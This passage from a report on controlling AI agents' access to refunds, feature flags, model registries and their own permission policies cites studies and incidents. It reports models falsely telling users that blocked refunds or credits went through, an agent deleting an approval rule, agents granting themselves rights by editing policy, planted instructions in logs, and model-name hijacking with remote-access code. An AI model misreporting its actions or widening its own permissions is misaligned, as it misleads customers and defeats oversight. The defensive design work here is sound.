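| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
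| GPT-5 with AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

The perfect scores largely follow from the design, because AGENT-C refuses any call that breaks the researchers' rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because it suggests that a precise refusal can help an agent find a permitted way to finish. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break the policy less often on their own.

With Qwen3-32B, an open model, AGENT-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds. AGENT-C also assumes that no other program changes the shop's records while the agent works. A real shop can't rely on this, so its billing service still has to check the payment method when it records the refund.

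### Permissions that run out

A service can also give an agent a permission that expires after one refund. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) introduces a language for such permissions. Each permission covers certain actions and resources and has a quota. A call needs remaining quota in both the user's list and the application's. If the user's list allows two refunds but the application's allows one, the second refund fails.

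Agenra deducts the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This is cautious, because a refund that seems to have failed may have gone through. But a refund that did fail then needs a new permission. A billing service with idempotency keys can avoid this by treating a retry as the same refund.

Such permissions can behave in surprising ways when someone changes them. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting objects, which works the same way for refunds. Suppose an agent has two permissions, and the software uses the first one that fits:

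- One refund for order 2
- One refund for order 1

The agent can refund both orders. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either order, intending to give the agent more freedom. When the agent refunds order 1, the software uses up the wider permission. The remaining permission covers only order 1, so the agent can refund order 1 again but can no longer refund order 2.

Agenra tests whether a change to the permissions would break any sequence of calls that worked before. Of 51 changes the researchers wrote, the test approved all 21 that preserved every earlier sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. It also approved a real change in which Dyad, an app builder, raised its free-message quota from five to ten. But Agenra's model of that change omits Dyad's practice of restoring quota when a message fails.

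Approving a change means only that the agent can still do its old work. In one test, an agent was supposed to send a report once. Raising the quota to two passed because the agent could still send the report, but it also allowed the agent to send it again. A company that changes its refund quotas would need a separate test for payments that should never happen.

In trials with agents, attackers got the Qwen model to send private data in 15 of 20 runs without protection and in none with Agenra. A simpler hand-written check also stopped every attempt, so Agenra's main advantage seems to be in testing changes. Its proofs assume that calls run one at a time, so a service that handles refunds in parallel still needs conditional updates to prevent races.

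### Promising a credit

All of these controls act on requests to change a record, so they don't stop an agent from telling a customer that a refund is on its way. The customer may rely on that statement even though it changes nothing in the ledger.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated companies where a gateway blocked every change. Each model did all 41 tasks three times. In one task, the user asked the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no available tool could issue credits. In another, a customer demanded a full refund after an outage, but the contract didn't allow one.

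Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then said it had gone through. In most tasks, the error message had stated plainly that nothing had changed. Another 93 runs contained a promise that no record supported. These totals cover all kinds of work, including patient records. Every model made both mistakes at least once. In the outage task, one model told the customer that Finance had approved a full refund, although it had never contacted Finance.

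On the six tasks about refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes in 18 runs each, while Claude Opus 5.5 made at least one mistake in 12 of its 18 runs, despite having one of the lowest error rates overall. Some tasks also pushed agents towards false statements. In one, the company instructed the agent to say that a refund request was with Finance for review, though nobody had sent it there.

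The results show that blocking every write doesn't prevent false promises. They can't establish how often agents make such promises in ordinary use, because the researchers work on the product that simulates the companies and designed each task to tempt the agent into a mistake.

#### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A chatbot's promise can cost a company money even when the refund system works correctly. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a tribunal in British Columbia, involved a customer who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the website correctly stated that the discount didn't apply to completed travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

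The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misled the customer, and rejected its argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to an agent that promises a credit.

Stettler and colleagues cite the ruling as a case where the model decided "with no hard stop". But Air Canada needed control over what the chatbot told customers. A hard stop on payments wouldn't have helped, because the airline had already refused to pay.

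#### Writing confirmations from the ledger

Sadon and colleagues recommend that companies check an agent's report of a completed action against the system. A company can go further by having the billing service confirm refunds itself. After committing a refund, the billing service sends the customer a fixed message with the amount and a reference number from the ledger. The company can instruct the agent to refer customers to this message, and the chat window can display a notice that no refund is final without it.

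The agent can still promise a refund or credit in its own words. Software could hold any reply that mentions one until it finds a matching ledger entry, but it might miss an unusual phrasing or block a harmless explanation of the refund policy. For replies about a specific refund, the service could use only prepared sentences, with code filling in the amounts. Customers would get stiffer answers, and a person would have to handle questions the sentences don't cover.

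If a false promise of credit still reaches the user, the service shouldn't add the credit automatically, because the model's text would then have granted it. The service can open a case with a copy of the conversation, and a staff member authorised to issue credits can decide whether to honour the promise.

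## Who may change feature flags and registry assets?

A wrong refund affects one customer's account, but a wrong feature flag can within seconds change what every user at companies A and B can do, and a wrong registry entry can replace the model that answers them.

The service's staff change feature flags and registry assets through its control plane, the part that changes configuration and policies rather than serving users. The support agent works in the part that serves users. It may need to read a flag, for example to explain why someone at company B can't find the export button, but no conversation with a customer requires it to turn exports on.

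The agent should have no credential that lets it write to the control plane, so that it can't change a flag for any user, whatever the task. An engineer can test this by attempting a write with the agent's credential and confirming that it fails.

An agent can use feature flags without permission to change them. Casalboni (2026), in *How can feature flags act as kill switches*, a post for the flag company Unleash, recommends that applications read flags from a local copy so that the applications keep working when the flag service is down. A program that uses such a copy needs only read permission.

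### One flag change, from draft to rollback

Engineers may still want an agent's help with flags. They can use a separate agent whose credential lets it submit proposals and nothing else. Suppose Ravi, an engineer at the service, wants to turn on a finished export function for company B. The drafting agent prepares this change:

```
flag:         csv-export
tenant:       company-b
environment:  production
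change:       off -> on
based_on:     flag version 14
stages:       10% of users, then 50%, then everyone
```

Several products can limit an agent to drafting changes that have no effect until they are approved. Datadog's *Permissions and Access Control for Feature Flags* describes a Contributor level that lets people and service accounts suggest changes but not approve them. CloudBees' *Flag approval requests and reviews* describes a similar rule, under which contributors who don't have the right to save changes must submit them for approval. Unleash's agent interface acts with the permissions of its access token, and in environments that require a change request, it submits one instead of making the change.

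Next, automated tests confirm that the flag is still at version 14 and that the change affects only company B. They then turn the flag on in a test copy of the service and check that B's exported file contains none of A's data. The agent may suggest test cases, but it must not be able to edit the tests its own draft has to pass.

A second person then reviews the change. In Datadog's *Feature Flags Approvals*, the reviewer sees a comparison of the old and new settings, a description and the affected environment. The reviewer should rely on the comparison, because a model may have written the description.

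Even when a flag change needs approval, it's easy to end up with only one person involved. Datadog requires approval from another user with write access to the flag. If the agent submits the draft through its own service account, Ravi, who instructed it, might count as that other user and approve a change that nobody else has seen. The rule should bar whoever instructed the agent from approving the change.

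Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a different arrangement for the company's internal tool servers. Agents act with the permissions of the employee using them, and the system labels each write with the client program and session. A change would appear as Ravi's, made through an agent, so a ban on approving one's own changes would apply to it. But the agent starts with all of Ravi's rights, so Cloudflare also restricts individual tools.

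After the review, the approval service signs a digest of the change (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) with a key that neither Ravi nor the agent can use. The release software checks the signature before writing the change, so nobody can alter the tenant or the value after the review. The signed text should also include the flag's version and an expiry time. Datadog lets people apply an approved change at any later time, which could lead to the stale approvals that Santos-Grueiro found in agent products. However, Datadog does ask for fresh confirmation if a scheduled start time has passed when the reviewer acts.

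The release itself happens in stages. LaunchDarkly, another flag software company, gives an example in its tool descriptions for agents. A new checkout page goes to 10% of users for an hour and then to 50% for another hour, while software monitors the error rate. If errors rise, the software reverses the change. Otherwise, it extends the new page to everyone. A staged release can still miss a fault that produces no errors, such as an export that includes too much data.

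The log records who proposed, approved and applied each change, and through which agent. Rolling back to a previously approved value needs no new review, but it can't recall a file that a user has already downloaded. An older software version may contain a security hole that the newer one fixed, so the release software needs a list of versions it must never restore.

### What flag products let agents do

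Flag products now let agents do much more than draft changes. LaunchDarkly lists 111 tools for agents, and the sample requests in its guide include turning a flag on in all environments. When an environment requires approval, the toggle tool returns the attempted change so that the agent can submit it for review. According to the tool descriptions, a human reviewer must approve the change. The agent may then apply it.

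How much approvals protect a company depends on how it configures them. According to LaunchDarkly, only customers on select plans can make approval mandatory, and every preset project role except Viewer can approve flag changes. An agent with a reviewer's token might be able to approve its own request through the ordinary API, so the agent's token must not allow it to approve changes.

Some safeguards in the tool list depend on the model itself. Deleting a flag requires `confirm=true`, but the model fills in that field. Tags are a less obvious weakness, because one of the agent's tools can add or remove them. LaunchDarkly's release policies, which can make a flag go live gradually, may apply to flags with particular tags. Another tool's description tells the agent not to add tags automatically to make a policy match, but this is only guidance, so a company that relies on tags should restrict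 who can edit them. By comparison, AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage* describes a database tool server whose administrative operations stay off until someone changes a server setting, and then need confirmation for each call.

Other products have gaps that a buyer could easily miss. Kameleoon's approval process doesn't cover the on/off toggle, which requires a separate Production permission. ConfigCat's *MCP Server* offers tools for managing members and permissions as well as flags, so a powerful token meant for flag work could also let an agent change roles. Optimizely warns that creating or updating flags through its agent server modifies live data.

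For agents that only need read access, LaunchDarkly recommends both using a token with a read-only role and setting its local tool server to read-only. The token matters more because its limits still apply if the agent bypasses the tool server.

This evidence comes almost entirely from vendors' own documentation. The documentation describes what the controls should do, but doesn't measure how often agents change the wrong flag or how well reviewers catch these mistakes.

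### Flags with different consequences

A toggle tool takes a flag's name and a new value, and treats every flag alike. The consequences vary much more.

| Kind of flag | Example | Who should control it | One wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Exports for company B | The product's engineers, after tests and review | Users get unfinished software |
| Experiment | Two versions of a help page | The experiment's owner, within approved limits | The results become misleading |
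| Emergency switch | A new pricing calculation | On-call staff or an automatic rule | A fault continues, or a working feature stops |
| Paid entitlement | Advanced reports | The billing system, from contracts and payments | A customer loses what it bought, or gets it free |
| Security setting | A content filter | Security staff, with a second reviewer | Users lose protection |

The owner should record each flag's kind when creating it, and the control plane should use that record to choose the approval rule. The record needs the same protection as the flag. Otherwise an agent could relabel a security setting as an experiment and then change it under the looser rule.

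Permission to read feature flags is separate from permission to change them. Seeing that exports are on for company B doesn't let the support agent turn them on for company A. But a full list of flags could reveal unreleased products or the names of other customers, so the agent should receive only the values for the tenant in the current session.

#### Why a paid feature needs two checks

FeatBit's *Why Agent Systems Need Feature Flags, Not Just Permissions*, from another flag vendor, distinguishes permissions, which limit what an agent may ever access, from flags, which select the approved behaviour that is active now. Paid features need a similar division. A flag can record whether advanced reports are ready for use, while an entitlement records whether company B has bought them. The server should check both:

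```
function advanced_report(session):
    tenant = session.tenant_id
    if not flags.is_on("advanced-reports", tenant):
        return refuse("not available")
    if not entitlements.active(tenant, "advanced-reports"):
        return refuse("not in your plan")
    return build_report(tenant)
```

If the application checked only the flag, an engineer who turned it on for a test could give the reports to everyone. An application that kept an old copy of its flags might also keep offering the reports after company B had cancelled. Hiding the button in the browser doesn't help, because a user or an agent can send the request directly.

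The supporting guidance is general. RAND's *Access Controls* lists OWASP's advice to check permissions on every request and in the right place, but doesn't mention paid features.

### May an agent switch things off?

One compromise is to let agents switch features off but not on. The main argument for this is speed. Casalboni estimates that reversing a software release takes between four and forty minutes, while a flag takes effect in seconds. An engineer may also be slow to notice an alert at three in the morning. If an agent wrongly disables exports, users temporarily lose a feature, which is usually better than leaking data.

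A service can give a model a switch that changes one flag in one direction. LaunchDarkly, for example, offers triggers, which are secret web addresses that each either turn one flag on or turn it off in one environment. A tool could keep the address in its own code and offer the model a single operation without arguments, such as `stop_exports()`. The model could not use it to change another flag or reverse the change. Anyone who obtained the address could use it, so it must stay out of the model's input.

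Turning a feature flag off doesn't always reduce risk. Turning off a content filter exposes users to whatever it was blocking, and turning off advanced reports withholds something company B has paid for.

Even emergency switches are often inverted, so that turning the flag on turns a feature off. In Casalboni's standard pattern, turning on `killswitch.new-pricing-engine` makes the application return to its old pricing code. An agent that could only turn flags off would be unable to stop faulty new pricing code, but could restart it after an engineer had stopped it.

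In LaunchDarkly, turning off a flag's targeting makes the application use a separately stored, editable "off" value. One flag can also be a prerequisite for another, so disabling a seemingly harmless feature might disable a filter that depends on it.

The permission should therefore name the values that an agent may set for each flag. If D(f) is that set for flag f, the control plane accepts a new value v only when

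v ∈ D(f)

| Flag | What happens when it is on | Values the agent may set |
|---|---|---|
| `csv-export` | Users can export files | Off |
| `killswitch.new-pricing-engine` | The old pricing code runs | On |
| `content-filter` | The service blocks harmful replies | On |
| `advanced-reports` | Paying customers can use the reports | None |

A flag missing from the list has an empty set, so the agent can't change it. Before adding a flag to the list, staff should check its stored "off" value and every flag that depends on that flag.

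Datadog makes it easier to add an approval requirement than to remove one. Someone with write permission and Contributor or Editor access can require approval for changes to an existing flag, but removing that requirement also takes an override permission. For the flags themselves, Datadog's approval rules cover both enabling and disabling. This protects content filters, but it can delay an emergency stop unless someone with the override permission is available.

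An outsider can also abuse an agent that can only change flags in the safer direction, such as by turning features off. An agent that looks for faults has to read logs and error reports, and an outsider might plant an instruction in them to disable exports for everyone. Datadog gives a similar warning about the content its agent server returns.

Where software can measure the fault, ordinary code can operate the switch instead of an agent, for example when the error rate stays above 5% for two minutes. Planted text can't change that calculation, although someone could still trigger the switch by causing errors on purpose. Limiting repeated switching and alerting a person immediately would reduce the disruption. An agent's judgement is more useful for faults that simple measurements miss, such as prices that are valid numbers but far too low.

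### Who owns a name in a registry?

Running systems usually ask a registry for an asset by name, so whoever controls the name can change what they load.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a stranger can gain that control. They studied Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, which identifies each model by its author's name and the model's name. When an author deleted an account, anyone could register the author's name again and upload a different model at the old address.

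Deleting a model at least causes an error in programs that try to load it, which warns their developers. Developers get no warning if the author moves the model to a new account before deleting the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same programs load the stranger's model.

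Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On each platform, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed. They then registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model. They removed the code after both tests.

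The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. That figure measures exposure, not actual takeovers, and the two break-ins were the researchers' own demonstrations. The demonstrations worked on major commercial platforms. One of these, Google's, had marked the model as verified for deployment, but the files behind the model's name could still change later.

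Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. This reduces the risk but may not eliminate it. If someone claims a missing author's name between two scans, a scan that looks only for missing authors would not flag the model. A registry can prevent this by never giving a used name to a new owner.

#### Versions that can't change

Users can protect themselves by asking for exact contents. If a file's contents are x, its digest is

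d = H(x)

where H is a public function that produces a short code. Changing even one character of x gives a different code, and with a strong function nobody can practically create a different file with the same one. A registry that identifies each version by its digest can't replace the file without changing the identifier.

Saraf and Balassiano similarly recommend that programs loading a model from Hugging Face request a specific commit, a saved state of the model's files. If a stranger takes over the model's name but doesn't have that commit, the request should fail instead of loading different files. For important systems, they also recommend scanning the model and then copying it to trusted storage, so that it remains available if the original disappears.

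A digest can't show whether the first version was safe or who approved it. A reviewer can address this by signing a statement such as "version d may run in production for company A". The signature must cover the digest, because approval of the name alone would apply to anything a later owner uploaded under that name. The agent must not have access to the signing key, either directly or through a build script it can edit.

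#### An upload without a release

Suppose company A's assistants use a model called `invoice-helper`. They load whichever version has the label "production", which the release software can move from one version to another. A training agent improves the model and uploads version 8:

| Version | Digest | Uploaded by | Approved by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `41c9…` | Training agent | Mei | production |
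| 8 | `e07b…` | Training agent | Nobody | None |

The agent then tries to move the label to version 8. Its credential permits uploads only, so the registry refuses, and company A's assistants continue to use version 7. The agent can submit a request with its test results, but Mei, who reviews models for the service, runs a separate set of tests that the agent can't edit. If she is satisfied, she signs the digest of version 8. The release software has the only credential that can move the label, and it uses this code:

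```
begin transaction
    version  = registry.get("invoice-helper", digest)
    approval = approvals.find(digest, "company-a", "production")
    if approval is missing, expired or revoked: refuse
    if approval.signer in [version.uploader, version.requester]: refuse
    if current production digest != approval.replaces: refuse
    move the "production" label to digest
    write the change to the log
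commit
```

The `replaces` field records that Mei approved a change from version 7. If someone else has moved the label since she approved it, the release stops and she reviews the change again. The software could also use a temporary label to send a small share of requests to version 8 first, and go back to version 7 if error rates rise.

This design is illustrative, and registry products may not separate upload, approval and deployment so cleanly. A company should test its own registry with the agent's real credential, including attempts to overwrite version 7, delete it or transfer its name. If the upload right allows any of these, the agent can affect production without changing the label.

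The separation also fails if running systems load the newest version instead of a labelled one. The training agent could then put version 8 into production just by uploading it. Some tools select the newest version by default. Saraf and Balassiano warn that the usual command for loading a Hugging Face model fetches the latest version automatically. A LaunchDarkly tool for editing an AI assistant's settings selects the latest version of a newly chosen model configuration unless the caller specifies one.

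The same tool can change the assistant's instructions. If the training agent could use it on `invoice-helper`, the agent could change the model's behavior without changing the "production" label or the digest of version 7. Mei should therefore approve a single release record that lists the digests of the model, its prompt and its tools, and the release software should move all three together.

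## How is an agent kept from changing the rules that bind it?

The training agent can't put version 8 of `invoice-helper` into production because its credential permits only uploads. That limit is stored in the registry's policy. If the agent could edit the policy, it could give itself the right to move the "production" label, then move the label to version 8. Every permission check would work correctly, because the edited policy would allow the change.

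### The right to edit the policy

Suppose the support agent's policy can grant five rights, and the agent currently has three of them:

| Right | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes |
| Send replies | Yes |
| Issue refunds | No |
| Set roles | No |
| Edit this policy | Yes |

Someone reading this list might conclude that the agent can't issue refunds or change roles. In fact it can do both after one extra step, because it can add the missing right to its policy first. If R is the set of rights an agent has and W is the set it could write into its policy, its effective rights are

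R ∪ W

In this case W contains all five rights, so the agent can do everything the policy could ever permit. A narrower editing right makes W smaller. For example, if the agent could add only rights to read records, W wouldn't include refunds. But if the agent can edit a helper agent's policy and give the helper instructions, W must also include whatever the helper could then do.

Deleting a rule can expand an agent's rights as much as adding one. The coding agent deleted company B's approval rule while tidying a folder, so refunds no longer needed a person's approval, even though the agent had not written a new permission.

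Other checks can still limit the damage, because the decision point allows only what the user, the agent and the task all permit, or E = U ∩ G ∩ T. An agent that can edit its own rights can make G as large as the policy permits, leaving U ∩ T as the limit. If it can also set the task's limits, only U remains, and an agent working for Dana can do almost anything Dana can.

The same problem arises when a model turns a user's request into a policy for the task. Surapani and colleagues call this a circularity, because the model writes the policy that is supposed to limit it, and a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself more permissions. They suggest showing the user a readable version of the policy to approve or narrow, using templates approved in advance for common tasks, or developing formal methods that translate requests into rules. They found no version of these approaches with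 formal guarantees. Templates suit a service with a fixed set of administrative tasks, since the model then chooses among limits that people have already reviewed.

### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

The service should store the policy outside any folder the agent can write to, and a different account should own it:

```
/srv/agent/work/     owner: support-agent   agent may read and write
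/srv/policy/         owner: policy-admin    agent may read only
```

Both the file and its folder need this protection. On Unix-like systems, a program that can write to a folder can usually delete and replace a file there, even if a different account owns the file. An engineer should therefore log in with the agent's account and try to edit, delete, rename and replace the policy. If the policy is in a database, the equivalent protection is a separate database credential that the agent can't obtain.

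A developer's own account is a poor choice of owner for these files, because coding agents often run under it. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records CVE-2025-53773, a since-fixed flaw that let an outsider run code on a developer's computer. In such an attack, any settings that the developer's account can edit would also be at risk.

The agent also shouldn't load its own policy, because it could load a different file or skip the step. A separate process should read the policy from a fixed location before the agent starts, check the reviewer's signature, and then allow or refuse the agent's requests. The agent can send requests to this process but can't restart it or change its settings.

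A valid signature doesn't prove that a policy is current. Suppose version 5 allowed refunds and version 6 removed them. Both have genuine signatures, so someone could allow refunds again by putting version 5 back. The process should refuse any version older than the last one it loaded, unless someone authorised to change policy approves the rollback. It should also refuse all requests if it can't find the policy, because otherwise deleting the file would remove every limit.

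### When the agent changes but its policy doesn't

An agent can gain abilities while its policy stays the same. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that install plugins, connect to new tool servers, rewrite their own instructions or load newly trained versions of their models. If a coding agent has permission to run installed packages and then installs a new one, it can do whatever the package does, even though the person who granted the permission approved the agent as it was before the installation.

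Planted text makes this worse, because an instruction that gets the agent to install a tool can affect everything the agent does for the rest of the session, rather than causing a single unauthorised action.

One remedy is to tie the agent's credentials to its exact configuration. A trusted process computes a digest such as

c = H(model version, instructions, tool list, memory)

and the credential works only while the digest stays the same. If someone adds a tool, the digest changes and the agent needs fresh authorisation. The process must read these values itself, because an agent could report its old configuration. It also needs an exact model version, not a name such as "latest".

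Memory is harder to include in the digest. An agent that takes notes changes its memory constantly, so covering every note would invalidate the credential many times a day. But if the digest left memory out, it wouldn't detect a note that works as a new instruction, such as "refunds under $500 never need a reason".

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, address this by having each grant list the kinds of change it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. The right response depends on what changed:

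| Change | Why the old grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Actions now come from a different decision process | Test the agent again |
| A new tool or credential | The agent may reach more than before | Recalculate its rights, and ask for a new grant if it needs more |
| A new helper agent | Nobody evaluated the helper | Give it fewer rights, for its subtask only |
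| A new stage of work, such as moving from testing to release | Mistakes have larger consequences | Require approval to enter the stage |

The last row applies even when the agent itself hasn't changed at all.

Zhang and Zhang also give every grant a fixed ceiling, B. Software may propose a different set of active rights during a task, but the agent receives only

P = P_proposed ∩ B

The active rights can shrink at any time and can grow again below B if the grant's conditions allow it. Only a new grant can raise B. Good test results might justify activating more rights below B, but they can't raise B, because the agent may have produced those results itself.

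Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly identifies its possible effects. They report no experiment, and the second condition is hard to meet. If a tool's new version also sends a copy of each file elsewhere, a monitor with information only about the old version would approve the tool's use without accounting for the copying.

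Surapani and colleagues also question whether agents should extend themselves outside a controlled test environment. A service can let an agent try a plugin in a sandbox that holds no real credentials. Moving the plugin into production would require a reviewed release like any other.

### Three layers of policy

Several parties have a claim to set the rules of a shared service: the provider that runs it, the tenants that answer for their own staff, and the users, who may each want extra limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that a customer-service agent has to serve people with conflicting goals, so no single user's wishes should determine its permissions. Otherwise a malicious user could make the agent act for them.

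In a layered policy, the provider sets the outer limit, the tenant may tighten it, and the user may tighten it further. Suppose Sam, who handles refunds at company B, uses an assistant with these settings:

| Setting | Provider | Company B | Sam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Read tickets, issue refunds, send email | Read tickets, issue refunds, run code | Read tickets, issue refunds, send email | Read tickets, issue refunds |
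| Content filter (0 to 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest refund | $500 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| Refunds | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |

The service combines the lists of tools by intersection. If Aₚ, Aₜ and Aᵤ are the tools that the provider, tenant and user allow, the assistant gets

A = Aₚ ∩ Aₜ ∩ Aᵤ

Company B listed a tool for running code, but the provider doesn't allow that tool, so listing it has no effect. Sam can't use email because Company B didn't list it.

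For the filter, a higher number means stricter, so the service takes the highest of the three:

f = max(fₚ, fₜ, fᵤ) = max(1, 3, 2) = 3

It takes the lowest refund limit for the same reason. For decisions about an action, "never" is the strictest, followed by "ask" and then "allow". As with the two policies in Millstone and colleagues' gateway, the order of the layers doesn't matter, and no tenant or user can exceed the provider's limit.

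Many configuration systems instead let the most specific setting override broader ones. Under that rule, Sam's filter setting of 2 would replace company B's 3, and his $300 limit would replace its $200. This is convenient for settings such as display language, but it lets users undo their employer's restrictions.

The service also has to distinguish a missing setting from an empty one. If Sam never chooses any tools, the service should use whatever the provider and company B both allow. If he deliberately removes every tool, the assistant should get none. Code that treats an empty list as "no restriction" would instead give it every tool that the provider and company B both allow. A tool missing from the provider's list has to stay forbidden, because no outer layer exists to supply a limit.

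Some settings don't have an obviously stricter direction. For example, keeping logs longer helps auditors but exposes more personal data if someone steals the logs. The provider could set a minimum and a maximum and let the tenant choose a value in that range, or give the whole decision to one party.

#### Undoing a restriction

Suppose Sam sets his filter to 3 and later wants to return to 2. This loosens his own layer, and if company B's setting were 1, it would also loosen the result. The service can safely allow this because Sam is only removing a limit he added.

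To do this, the service has to store each layer separately and recalculate the result after every change. If it stored only the result, it couldn't tell whether the 3 came from Sam or from his employer. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that replies to permission prompts could remove a coding agent's restrictions. It concludes that a system with no record of who wrote each rule should accept only changes that keep every forbidden action forbidden.

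If the agent is allowed to tighten some limits automatically, an outsider could abuse this to take away tools a customer needs. The user or an administrator, but not the agent, should therefore be able to reverse such a change.

### Loosening a limit for medical use

A provider's limit may be right for most tenants and wrong for a few. For example, company C, a chain of clinics, might join the service. The provider sets its filter on drug information to 3, which blocks details of dangerous doses, but doctors need those details when they treat an overdose.

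Company C can't lower the filter itself, because its settings can only tighten the provider's. It applies to the provider, whose staff check that it is a licensed clinic and decide who there needs the information. They then record a grant:

```
tenant:      company-c
applies_to:  users with the role "clinician"
setting:     drug-information filter
change:      provider limit 3 -> 1
expires:     in 12 months
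approved_by: two members of the provider's safety staff
```

The grant changes only the provider's layer for these users. If company C also sets the filter to 1 for clinicians, and a nurse chooses 2, the nurse gets max(1, 1, 2) = 2. Company C's appointment assistant, which talks to patients, still has the provider's limit of 3.

The service takes a user's role from the login session, not from the chat. The agent may help company C fill in the application, but the provider has to check the licence with someone other than the agent. If the provider doesn't renew the grant, the limit returns to 3 when the grant expires.

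The filter will refuse legitimate medical questions until the provider approves a clinic's application, and a small clinic may lack the staff to apply. The provider can prepare a standard grant for clinics so that only the licence check takes time. It can also rule out grants for some limits, such as the ban on reading another tenant's data.

### When "always" becomes a rule

A person who chooses "always" instead of approving an action once is in effect editing the policy, because that choice sets a rule for actions that nobody has proposed yet.

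Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows how easily someone can misjudge such a rule. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026 and describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Later that month, according to Mint, technology reviewer Matt Robb said that Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address.

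Robb then realised that he had chosen "Always" for a permission. He had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta said the agent had not gone beyond its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer. Mint also mentions a separate error in how a price was displayed.

PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes Sentinel, an enforcement program that runs on the same virtual machine as Meta's AI agent, Muse, but is isolated from it at the system level. According to Meta, Muse can't reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel prompts the user for permission when it determines that this is necessary. A separate program like this can keep an agent from changing a rule, but it can't correct a rule that permits more than the user intended.

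Robb owned the keyboard and had every right to sell it, so a check of his rights would have passed. He needed a narrower form of standing consent. For example, he could have let the agent answer questions about the keyboard for a week but required it to ask him before accepting a price or sharing an address.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers this kind of choice. According to Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), ConLeash reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that "always allow" options reduce interruptions but quietly widen what the agent may do.

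### How carefully people approve

Yan tested whether people would control an agent better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

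One group of participants approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
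|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unwanted actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked every unwanted action that reached them, but participants wrote only 16 of these rules.

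The approval rates aren't perfectly comparable. People who chose "never" didn't see the matching prompts, so the third group's 67% partly reflects who still saw them. Yan also assigned some later participants only to that group. Participants may have been less careful because no real money or messages were at stake. The gap in blocked actions between the first and third groups remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the smaller gap with the second group did not.

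The "ask" rule is the main problem for protected state, because it protects company B only if the person who answers the prompt rejects bad requests. If the support agent never has a good reason to change roles, "never" is the safer rule, even if nobody expects a careless approval.

A rule also works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. Yan built a separate system that uses a model to sort tools into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. Developers should therefore check by hand the labels of tools that can change protected state, and prevent the agent from editing those labels.

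#### Approval from habit

People may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing agent-written code and found that approvals rose while comments fell by 28%. The reviewers might have learned to trust good work, or a growing backlog might have pushed them towards approval. The researchers think habit best explains the two changes together, because reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. They couldn't rule out that some of the reduced effort was sensible.

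*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt had given too little information. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. A few reports evidently involved both problems.

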